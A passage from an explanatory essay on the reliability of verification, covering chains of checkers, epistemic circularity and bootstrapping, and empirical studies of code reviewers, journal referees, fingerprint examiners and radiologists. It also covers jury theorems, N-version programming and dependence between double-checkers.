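
*L* = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*L*, which gives *L* = *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*)

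Here *L* is 0.5/0.6, or 5/6. Subtracting the equation for *L* from the one for *P*(*n*) shows how fast the chain gets there:

*P*(*n*) − *L* = (*a* − *b*)(*P*(*n* − 1) − *L*) = (*a* − *b*)ⁿ(*P*(0) − *L*)

Each link therefore multiplies the influence of the last person, the terminal verifier, by *a* − *b*, which is 0.4 in this example. After five links about 1% of it is left, so her reliability hardly affects the result. The work is right with probability 83.5% if she is certainly reliable and 82.5% if she is certainly unreliable.

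Extra levels can even raise the probability. With *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.3 and even odds that the last person is reliable, the probability rises from 0.55 towards 0.6 as the chain gets longer.

The multiplication that readers found in Hume is the special case where *b* is zero, which means work can never be right unless its checker is reliable. The table compares this case with two others. All three chains end in a person who is certainly reliable.

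| Links | *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0 | *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.995, *b* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.860 | 0.990 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.844 | 0.985 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.835 | 0.975 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.833 | 0.952 |
| No end | 0 | 0.833 | 0.5 |

In the last column *a* − *b* is 0.99, so about 95% of the last person's influence remains after five links, and reducing it to 1% would take roughly 460. If that person were certainly unreliable, work five links away would have only a 2.5% chance of being right. Ken Thompson's corrupted compiler is close to this case. A new compiler is very probably clean if the compiler used to build it was clean, and almost certainly sabotaged if that compiler was designed to pass on sabotage, so the newest version is barely more trustworthy than the oldest.

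The same column ends at one half, which amounts to having no opinion. This happens whenever *a* and *b* add up to 1 (and *b* is above zero), because *L* is then *b*/2*b*. Millican mentions a report that passes from one person to the next, with no other source to compare it with. After enough retellings, the listener should have no idea whether it is true. So Hume's conclusion, as Millican reads it, holds for some very long chains, but it fails where the work has a good chance of being right regardless of who checked it.

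### Where the numbers come from

Atkinson and Peijnenburg chose their values of *a* and *b* for illustration, and their general point doesn't depend on them. But the manager's position depends on the values for his engineer, which he doesn't know.

In the shop's original example, 95.5% of approved changes were sound if the engineer caught 60% of defects, and 91.4% if she caught only 20%. If we call her reliable in the first case and unreliable in the second, *a* is 0.955 and *b* is 0.914. If those are the only possibilities, the manager's confidence in an approved change should not fall below 91.4%, however much the manager doubts her. That floor is high mainly because 90% of the changes were sound before she reviewed them. If she reviewed a contractor whose changes were sound only half the time, *a* would fall to about 0.70 and *b* to about 0.54. The manager may also be guessing about the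 quality of the incoming work, as well as about her.

The remaining confidence may also be too low. At 5/6, one piece of work in six is wrong, while a shop that tolerates defects in only 1% of approved changes needs 99%. The manager still has some grounds for trust, contrary to the sceptic's conclusion, but they could easily be too weak to justify releasing the program.

### Marking one's own work

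The engineer's record is the obvious source of better numbers, but somebody has to score it. Suppose the manager asks her to score it herself, and she goes back over 200 old approvals and reports that every one was correct. If she never thinks about how programs handle time zones, she will have approved the same time-zone bugs twice. Reid, as cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compared this kind of check to asking a man whether he is honest.

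Her report is some evidence against random errors, because they would probably have shown up as contradictions between her two readings. The philosopher Alvin Goldman makes a similar point about eyesight, which would produce many inconsistent beliefs if it failed at random. But her perfect score is no evidence against systematic errors, because she would have given herself the same score with or without them.

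Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examines this problem for human faculties in general. To check someone's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, you can look, but then you are relying on eyesight too. If you set up a camera, someone has to look at the photographs. A long list of such checks might show that 97% of people's perceptual beliefs were true, but every entry would depend on perception. Alston calls an argument *epistemically circular* if its premises come from the source whose reliability it is supposed to establish. This is less blatant than ordinary circular reasoning, because "perception is reliable" is not one of the premises.

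Alston nevertheless thinks that such an argument can justify its conclusion. Someone who sees a tree may be justified in believing it is there without first establishing that eyesight works, and may then use many such beliefs as evidence that it does. He argues that demanding more would be a mistake. If seeing the tree isn't enough without a justified belief that eyesight is reliable, it is hard to see why the two together should be enough without a third thing to support them. We have to stop somewhere, so he asks why we shouldn't stop at seeing the tree. The argument for eyesight's reliability still can't persuade anyone who really doubts perception, since that person would reject every premise.

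The manager is in much the same position as the doubter, so Alston's defence is of little use to him. Alston later conceded that a crystal-ball gazer could use the same defence, arguing that if crystal balls are reliable, then their record, as read in the crystal ball, shows that they are. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (2016) argues that letting such arguments justify their conclusions has worse consequences than even Alston realised.

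### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel turned the problem into an objection to *reliabilism*, which Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, defines as the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. Vogel's example is Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's fuel gauge indicates. The gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it. One day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full. She also sees that the gauge reads "full", so she concludes that it was right this time. After many days of this, she has a long record of successes and infers that the gauge is reliable.

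Every step uses a reliable process, either the gauge, her eyesight or generalising from many cases, so reliabilism seems to imply that she now has good grounds for trusting the gauge. Yet she has learned nothing about it, because a gauge stuck at "full" would have earned the same perfect score. Vogel calls her procedure *bootstrapping*, and the engineer's self-scored record is another example of it.

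Some reliabilists accept the result. They argue that if a source could give us knowledge only after we had established its reliability, we would face the problem of the criterion again and would know nothing. James Van Cleve argues this too, and thinks that allowing some knowledge to come too easily is the only alternative to scepticism. This is a reasonable defence of perception and memory, which nobody can test without using them. It seems less convincing for a fuel gauge, which Roxanne could test by emptying the tank and putting in a measured amount of fuel.

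Others amend the theory. The version in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* also requires that the believer have no *defeaters*, which are reasons for giving the belief up. Michael Bergmann argues that once you have a reason to distrust a source, you can't regain your trust by consulting it again. That explains why the engineer's report shouldn't satisfy a manager who already suspects her. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Roxanne has no suspicions and has never looked into the matter, so the requirement doesn't stop her. Under a stronger amendment, a method justifies beliefs only if the person has tested it against other methods. This does stop her, and it is close to what a sensible employer would ask for.

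The philosopher David James Barnett thinks Roxanne goes wrong earlier, when she concludes from the gauge that the tank was full. In his view, it is illegitimate to rely on a questionable source about anything, including its own reliability. If he is right, a manager with no grounds for trusting the engineer is no better placed to rely on her when she approves a payment program than when she vouches for herself. A reliabilist could reply that the manager's belief in the program is justified as long as the engineer is in fact reliable. But the manager wants to know whether she is, and he can't learn that from reliabilism.

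A shop manager checking an engineer's program is better off than someone trying to show that human perception as a whole is reliable. Alston argues that anyone who wants every premise shown to be justified will end up arguing in a circle over sources as basic as perception. An engineer is not a basic source in this sense, because her work can be checked without relying on her. Customers' bank statements record what the program charged them whether or not she thought of time zones, and a manager who compares them with the listed prices is relying on eyesight and arithmetic, which the shop has to trust anyway.

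## How many errors do individual reviewers catch?

The shop's manager could learn from bank statements which charges were wrong, but only after customers had paid them. He could find out sooner how well his engineer catches errors by giving her a program whose errors he already knows and counting how many she reports. An error put into work for this purpose is called a *seeded error*. Researchers have tested programmers, journal referees and radiologists this way, and most of the results are poor.

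### Buying minus five days of holiday

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review about 140 lines of Java from a system that let employees buy extra holiday. The researchers did not mention security, but each of the two versions of the code contained one security flaw. One version inserted whatever the user typed as an employee number directly into a database command, so an attacker could add a command of their own. Programming textbooks warn about this flaw, which is called SQL injection. The other version accepted negative numbers, so an employee who bought minus five days of holiday would be owed money.

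Of the 80 people who received the textbook flaw, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the other 66 (21%) noticed the negative holiday. (The paper's text gives 18%, but its counts come to 21%.) Both flaws come from a failure to check what the user typed, and reviewers could see everything they needed on the screen. Braz and colleagues describe the textbook flaw as seven times more likely to be found, but that is a ratio of odds. The catch rate was about three times as high.

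Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the misses. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 of the 146 people found. Finding it had no detectable connection with finding the security flaw.

An engineer's catch rate therefore depends on which errors are in the work she reviews. If a company's programs contained the two flaws in equal numbers, reviewers like these would catch about 43% of them. If its programmers then learned to avoid SQL injection, the catch rate would drop to 21%, even though the reviewers would be just as good and the programs safer.

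Everyone in this experiment received faulty code, so it didn't measure how often the reviewers would have rejected sound code. A Berkeley dissertation, *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, describes a study that did record false alarms. It hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. Nobody found all seven, overall effectiveness was low, and the reviewers differed widely. Those who found more real flaws also tended to report more that did not exist, so some of the apparent difference in skill may be a difference in how readily they report a flaw.

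Reading code can be worthwhile even when reviewers miss many faults. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) compared reading with two kinds of testing, using four programs that contained 34 known faults. Their 74 participants included 32 professionals from NASA and one of its contractors. The readers worked out what each piece of a program did, combined the pieces into a description of the whole, and compared that with the specification. The professionals found more faults by reading than by either kind of testing, and found them faster, even though the code had no comments. Students gained no such advantage from reading. Testing tools have improved greatly since then, so the ranking might well be different today.

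People also differ widely in how many defects their tests find. *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025) reports an experiment in which students wrote tests for a program with 38 known defects. Seven of the students who worked without AI help found none, while the three best participants found nine each. Students could withhold their results, so the true number who found none may have been higher.

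### Referees and fingerprint examiners

Medical journals have run similar tests on their referees. *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998) describes one. Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* was about to publish, introduced eight weaknesses in its design, analysis and interpretation, and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. About 16% mentioned none, and 10% mentioned four or more.

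Ten years later, Sara Schroter and colleagues published *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* They had recruited 607 of the same journal's referees and sent them three papers in turn, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. Referees found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third.

The referees did a little better than these figures suggest. A referee who finds two fatal errors may see no reason to list the other seven, and if the journal then rejects the paper, the check has worked. In Schroter's study, more than 60% of the referees who recommended rejection had noticed that the allocation of patients to treatments was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of those who would have let the paper through.

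Fingerprint examiners do far better, at least with false matches, the mistake they most want to avoid. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (2011), Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Examiners could declare a match, rule one out, or decline to decide. When they reached a conclusion about prints from different sources, they wrongly declared a match 0.1% of the time. They wrongly ruled out a match for 7.5% of the pairs from the same source, and 85% of examiners did so at least once.

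If the claim being checked is that a suspect left the print, a wrong match is a miss and a wrong exclusion is a false alarm. The examiners therefore missed almost nothing but raised false alarms fairly often. This is the balance one would hope for, because a false match can put an innocent person in prison. But the examiners could decline to decide on hard pairs, and the holiday system's reviewers could not, so these numbers don't show that examiners are better at their job than programmers.

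| Study | Reviewers | Errors to find | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues | 146, mostly developers | One security flaw each | 65% (SQL injection), 21% (negative number) | No sound code to reject |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 journal referees | Eight weaknesses in one paper | About 25% | Not counted |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 journal referees | Nine major errors per paper | 29% on the first paper | Not counted |
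| Ulery and colleagues | 169 fingerprint examiners | False claims that two prints match | 99.9%, where they decided | 7.5%, where they decided |

Ulery's team retested 72 of the examiners on some of the same pairs about seven months after the first test. The examiners repeated roughly nine in ten of their decisions, but only about 30% of their wrong exclusions and none of their four wrong matches. Most of the mistakes were thus closer to random error than to systematic error. If wrong exclusions were purely random, examiners who make them 7.5% of the time should have repeated only about 7.5% of them. They repeated more, probably because some pairs were hard.

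### When errors are rare

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the *prevalence effect*. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer "no".

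Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suspected that the volunteers often saw the tool but pressed "no" out of habit. When they let people correct their last answer, the effect mostly disappeared. This is a fair criticism of a fast laboratory task, but it can't easily explain the cancers missed in a breast-screening clinic. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

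If code reviewers behave the same way, the shop's earlier arithmetic was too optimistic, because it assumed that an engineer would catch 60% of defects however rare they became. Suppose the programmers improve until only 2% of changes are defective, and the engineer, who now rarely sees a defect, catches only 40% of them. About 1.3% of the changes she approves will then be defective, which is over the shop's limit of 1%. If she still caught 60%, the figure would be under 0.9%. The better programmers still help the shop a great deal, but it loses part of the gain because the engineer expects to find nothing.

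The prevalence effect is also a reason to distrust high scores from experiments. In most of the tests with seeded errors, every program or paper contained at least one, and a reviewer who suspects this will search harder than she does in routine work. The size of the effect in code review is uncertain, since following a program's logic for half an hour is very different from glancing at a picture.

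### The end of a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps for two hours and press a key whenever it took a double step. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he reported that they missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and over a quarter in each half hour after that. Most of the decline came early, so performance can drop even during a fairly short watch.

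Reviewers may give less attention to the files they see last. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Enrico Fregnan and colleagues planted two bugs in different files of a program and varied the order in which 106 people saw the files. For one bug, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. The order made no difference for the other bug, so the effect seems to depend on the kind of bug.

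### Looking for something else

After the first review of the holiday system, Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. They could evidently recognise the flaw but had been looking for other things; one said that at first he had mainly been checking for good programming practice. Only seven of the 52 people who had missed the negative number found it on the second attempt. Altogether, 60 of the 146 participants (41%) never found the flaw in their code.

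A second reading might have helped even without the warning. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 150 people to different instructions and giving each of them one review. The flaws this time were an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated encryption method. People told to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect vulnerabilities than people given no such instruction, though this may again be a ratio of odds, in which case the catch rates differed by less. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference.

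Reviewers may not realise how seldom they think about security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, asked 182 practitioners what they looked for when reviewing code, and nine mentioned security. When asked about security directly, 111 said they always considered it. Some may not have thought it worth listing, but the experiments suggest that many overlook it in practice.

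Telling reviewers what to look for can draw their attention away from everything else. In the holiday experiment, nobody who looked again for the security flaw reported the ordinary bug, although 70 people had missed it the first time. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths, and 20 failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a typical growth. Something similar can happen when a program suggests what to look at. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no more of the serious ones.

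None of this would help a reviewer who doesn't know that a given kind of flaw exists. Among the people who missed the SQL injection even after the warning, the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience. One said they hadn't known it was a vulnerability.

### From the experiment to the office

Reviewers at work have advantages over people in experiments. They usually know the program, and they can run it or ask its author what a puzzling line is for. They also have more reason to care. The participants in the holiday experiment were volunteers rewarded with a $5 donation to charity, and only 146 of the 472 people who opened the study's web page completed it properly. Braz and colleagues accept that people may pay more attention to their own projects.

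On the other hand, a reviewer at work may have ten more changes waiting and a colleague who wants an answer by lunchtime. The changes she reviews are also larger. Everything needed to find the holiday flaw fitted on one web page, whereas a real flaw may depend on how two distant parts of a program affect each other.

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect in Google's Chromium OS with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to catch defects they could understand from a few lines, such as a wrongly calculated buffer size, than defects that required a wider view of the program or showed up only when it ran. They were also less likely to catch a defect when the change affected more directories.

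The data can show which kinds of defect tend to escape review, but not how many. The researchers found the 516 catches by searching review comments for words such as "overflow", and they traced the misses back from security bugs that people had later discovered and fixed. Defects that nobody has noticed yet appear in neither group, so 516 out of the total of 890, or 58%, is not a reliable catch rate.

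*Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet et al., 2023) found a similar gap in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and in the programming language PHP. Errors in handling memory and other resources accounted for 17–29% of the known vulnerabilities but only 4–9% of the coding weaknesses that reviewers raised. Even when a reviewer raised a concern, the project accepted the change with the discussion still unresolved in 6–9% of cases.

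Seeded errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, because experimenters can plant only errors they have thought of and may make them too obvious or too obscure. Basili and Selby partly avoided this by using many faults that programmers had made while writing the programs. But somebody had already found those faults. If some errors are so subtle that nobody notices them, no experiment with known errors will include them, and the measured catch rates will be too high.

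### Can a manager pick the good reviewers?

Reviewers differ greatly in effectiveness, and years of experience seem to be a poor guide to which ones to hire. The Berkeley dissertation found no correlation between its 30 reviewers' effectiveness and either their experience or their education. With so few people, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.36 to reach statistical significance, so a modest benefit from experience could easily have gone undetected.

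Braz and colleagues studied a larger group and found that years of professional programming did not significantly predict who caught the flaw in the holiday system. People who had reviewed code more often during the past year were more likely to catch it, as were those who said they actively considered security when writing code. This suggests practice helps more than seniority, although people who enjoy reviewing and are good at it may also choose to do more of it.

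In the Chromium OS records, by contrast, developers who had done more reviews were more likely to let a security defect through, which surprised Paul and colleagues. A project's most experienced reviewers probably receive its most difficult changes, and they may be overloaded, so this result doesn't show that reviewing makes people worse at it. The researchers controlled for many other features of each review, but they can't have measured everything that makes a change difficult. The holiday experiment avoids this problem because everybody reviewed almost the same code.

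Michael Callaham and John Tercier (2007) compared the training and experience of 306 referees for a medical journal with editors' ratings of their reports. Here too, most of the factors examined, including formal training in how to review, did not predict good reports. Referees from university hospitals and those with less than ten years' experience did slightly better. However, the ratings don't measure how many errors referees catch, since an editor may give a high rating to a clear and courteous report that misses a fatal flaw.

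The manager could instead ask the engineer how confident she is. Ashley Meyer and colleagues (2013) gave 118 doctors four written cases to diagnose, two fairly easy and two hard. The doctors were right about 55% of the time on the easy cases and 6% on the hard ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of ten. Diagnosing a patient isn't the same as checking someone else's work, but an engineer whose confidence matched her accuracy this poorly would give her manager very little warning that an approval was likely to be wrong.

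Some evidence about confidence is more encouraging. When Basili and Selby asked participants to estimate what share of the faults they had found, the code readers were more accurate than the testers. The fingerprint examiners in Ulery's study were less consistent on the pairs they had called difficult. So the manager may learn more by asking the engineer which changes she found hard than by asking how good she is, although a flaw she has never heard of won't make a change feel hard.

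Reviewers who spend longer on code may not catch more errors. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of it, but some was labelled as AI-generated. The reviewers spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled parts, but their eyes moved across the code in much the same way, and the researchers took this to mean that they were no more thorough. The researchers chose not to count how many of the planted faults each person found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped reviewers catch any.

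## Do more reviewers make a check more reliable?

A manager who can't tell which reviewers are good might use more of them. Suppose the shop's engineer and two colleagues all review every change, and each misses 40% of defects. If they make their mistakes independently, a defect gets past all three with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. Three mediocre reviewers would then catch as many defects as one excellent reviewer, and the manager wouldn't have to identify an excellent one.

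The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a more general result of this kind in 1785. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes his theorem as one about majority votes between two options, such as guilty and innocent, by voters who are competent and independent. A competent voter is one who is more likely to be right than wrong. If each voter is right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability:

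*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.6, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, a majority of five 68.3%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The figure approaches 100% as the group grows.

If voters are more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Only 21% of the reviewers in the holiday experiment noticed that an employee could buy minus five days of leave. If three reviewers each had a 21% chance of noticing the flaw, independently of one another, a majority would catch it about 11% of the time. If a single objection were enough to block the change, they would catch it about 51% of the time.

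The rule for combining verdicts therefore matters as much as the number of reviewers. The table assumes three independent reviewers who each miss 40% of defects and wrongly reject 5% of sound changes.

| Rule | Defective changes approved | Sound changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40% | 5% |
| All three must approve | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| Two of the three must approve | 35.2% | 0.7% |
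| Any one approval is enough | 78.4% | about 0.01% |

A shop can slip into the last rule without choosing it, if programmers whose changes are rejected may try another reviewer.

### Von Neumann's unreliable parts

Condorcet assumed that somebody counts the votes correctly. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1956) instead asked how a machine or a brain could work reliably when any of its parts might fail, including the parts that correct the others.

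His basic device takes three copies of a signal and outputs whatever at least two of them agree on. Let each incoming copy be wrong with probability *h*, so that the majority is wrong with probability *v* = 3*h*² − 2*h*³. The device itself malfunctions with probability *e* and then gives the opposite of the majority. Its output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the device works, or if the majority is right and the device malfunctions:

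*v*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *v*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*v*

If each input is wrong 10% of the time (*h*) and the voting device errs 1% of the time (*e*), the output is wrong 3.7% of the time. If three such outputs feed another device, the error falls to 1.4%, and further stages bring it to about 1.03%, where it stays. Voting removes most of the errors in the inputs, but the result can't be more reliable than the last device. The shop would face the same limit if three careful reviewers sent their comments to one tired person who decided which to act on.

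Von Neumann got around this by carrying each signal on a large bundle of wires and counting it as "yes" if nearly all the wires carried a "yes", so the result didn't depend on any single part. The bundles might need thousands of wires, and the parts still had to be fairly reliable. Warren McCulloch, in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, recalled that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

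Both results also need the errors to be sufficiently independent. If they are fully independent, one reviewer missing a defect doesn't change the chance that the next will miss it too. Such independence is plausible for faults like a loose wire but much less so for people's errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are in tension, partly because people often become competent by learning from the same evidence, which can mislead them all at once. They think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises, but they defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

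### Errors that nobody sees

Now suppose that 15% of the shop's defects are invisible to all three reviewers, perhaps because none of them has ever thought about time zones. Each still misses 40% of defects overall, so each must miss about 29.4% of the visible ones (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.294 = 0.4). If their misses on the visible defects are independent, the three together miss:

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.294³ = about 17%

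This is nearly three times the 6.4% the manager expected. He could not have found the difference by testing the reviewers one at a time, because each still catches 60%.

| Reviewers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if 15% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 15.2% |

No number of similar reviewers gets below 15%.

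Defects don't have to be completely invisible to cause this problem. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out what happens when some are merely harder than others. Let *m* be the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular defect. Two reviewers chosen separately both miss it with probability *m*², and averaging over all the defects gives:

chance that both miss = average of *m*² = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*

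The first term is the chance that both reviewers miss a defect if their misses are independent. The variance measures how much the defects differ in difficulty. It can't be negative, so two reviewers drawn at random from the same pool can't do better on average than they would if their misses were independent. In the shop, the first term is 16% and the variance adds about 6.4 percentage points, which gives the 22.4% in the table. This can happen even if the reviewers never talk to each other or copy each other's work.

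### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by voting. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write a program separately from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and acts on the majority's answer. The method depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption that John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in 1984. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports their experiment, in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The instructions forbade the students to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests, a different set for each program, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers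 then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program written in California failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together, so being taught by the same people doesn't explain the shared failures.

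Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

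Voting still helped in the experiment. In a later paper, Knight and Leveson gave the average failure rate as about 700 per million inputs for a single program and 40 per million for a majority vote among three, so voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about 1 per million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of about 40.

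### The argument that followed

Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed and promoted N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They said that Knight and Leveson had measured only their own casual process and classroom programmers, and that better discipline and testing would have removed most of the faults. In the critics' own experiment with six programs, identical faults were rare.

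About five years after the first results, Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was a mistake, because faults that look unrelated can make programs fail on the same input. They said the critics had not published the failure rates needed to test whether programs failed independently. They also said the 64-page specification in the critics' experiment dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

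This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, but Eckhardt and colleagues also ran a new experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, using 20 programs written at four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the group, which included one of the critics, also found that the failures were not independent. Voting helped here too, reducing the average failure rate from about 6,000 per million to 200.

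The programs were small and written by students, and Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other problems. A larger experiment could not have settled the matter for aircraft. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that the permitted failure rates are so low that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with them.

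Reviewing a program is a different task from writing one, but there is reason to expect reviewers to make the same mistakes as programmers. Knight and Leveson cite a study in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that people who devise tests are prone to the same mistakes as people who write programs. For example, a reviewer who believes that only an angle of 0 makes a straight line will miss the error in a program that checks only for 0.

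### A formula for the second checker

Nuclear engineers have to quantify the dependence between human actions when they estimate the risk of an accident. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983) defines five levels of dependence between one action and the next. An analyst picks a level by considering, for example, how close together the actions are in time and place. Let *k* be the probability that a second checker would miss an error if she were independent of the first. Each level has a formula for calculating, from *k*, the probability that she misses an error the first checker has already missed.

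| Dependence | Formula | If *k* = 40% | If *k* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 40% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 43% | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 49% | 15% |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 70% | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Two excellent checkers who each miss 1% of errors would both miss one error in 10,000 if they were independent. With "low" dependence they would both miss about six in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.0595), and with "high" dependence about 50. For checkers who each miss 40%, low dependence makes hardly any difference. A little dependence therefore raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor for excellent checkers than for poor ones. In the shop's example, where 15% of defects are invisible, the second reviewer misses 56% of the defects the first missed, which puts the pair between moderate and high dependence.

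Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook gave no documented basis for the 5%, 14.3% and 50% in its formulas for the three middle levels, and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts still use them unchanged after more than 40 years.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the percentages using student operators on a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they got values from about 20% to 100%. But one of the 100% values came from a single student who failed at both actions, and no pair had more than two such students. The same person performed both actions in each pair, so these figures can't show how two people affect each other.

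The handbook's failure formulas also assume that one error can only make the next more likely. Herberger and Boring (2016) note in *Human Failure Event Dependence* that an error can instead make the next one less likely. A reviewer who has seen a colleague miss something may look harder the next time.

### Two nurses and one syringe

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dangerous drug before a patient receives it. In an *independent* check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing her colleague's answer. In a *primed* check, she already knows the answer. Her colleague might, for example, hold up a syringe and say, "Five milligrams, all right?" A primed check is quicker, but the second nurse may well see what she has been told to expect.

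Johanna Westbrook and colleagues, in *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (2021), had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The rules required a second check for 3,563 of these. The nurses did 3,296 primed checks, in which one nurse shares information that may influence the nurse doing the check, and only 36 independent ones. Among doses that required a second check, those that got one were not significantly less likely to involve an error than those that did not. Each check took more than six minutes on average.

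There were too few independent checks to judge how well they work. Primed checks could have had a modest benefit that went undetected, because only 231 of the doses went without a full second check. When nurses could choose whether to double-check a dose, the odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they double-checked. People may check better when they think a check is needed, but the nurses who chose to double-check may also have been more careful.

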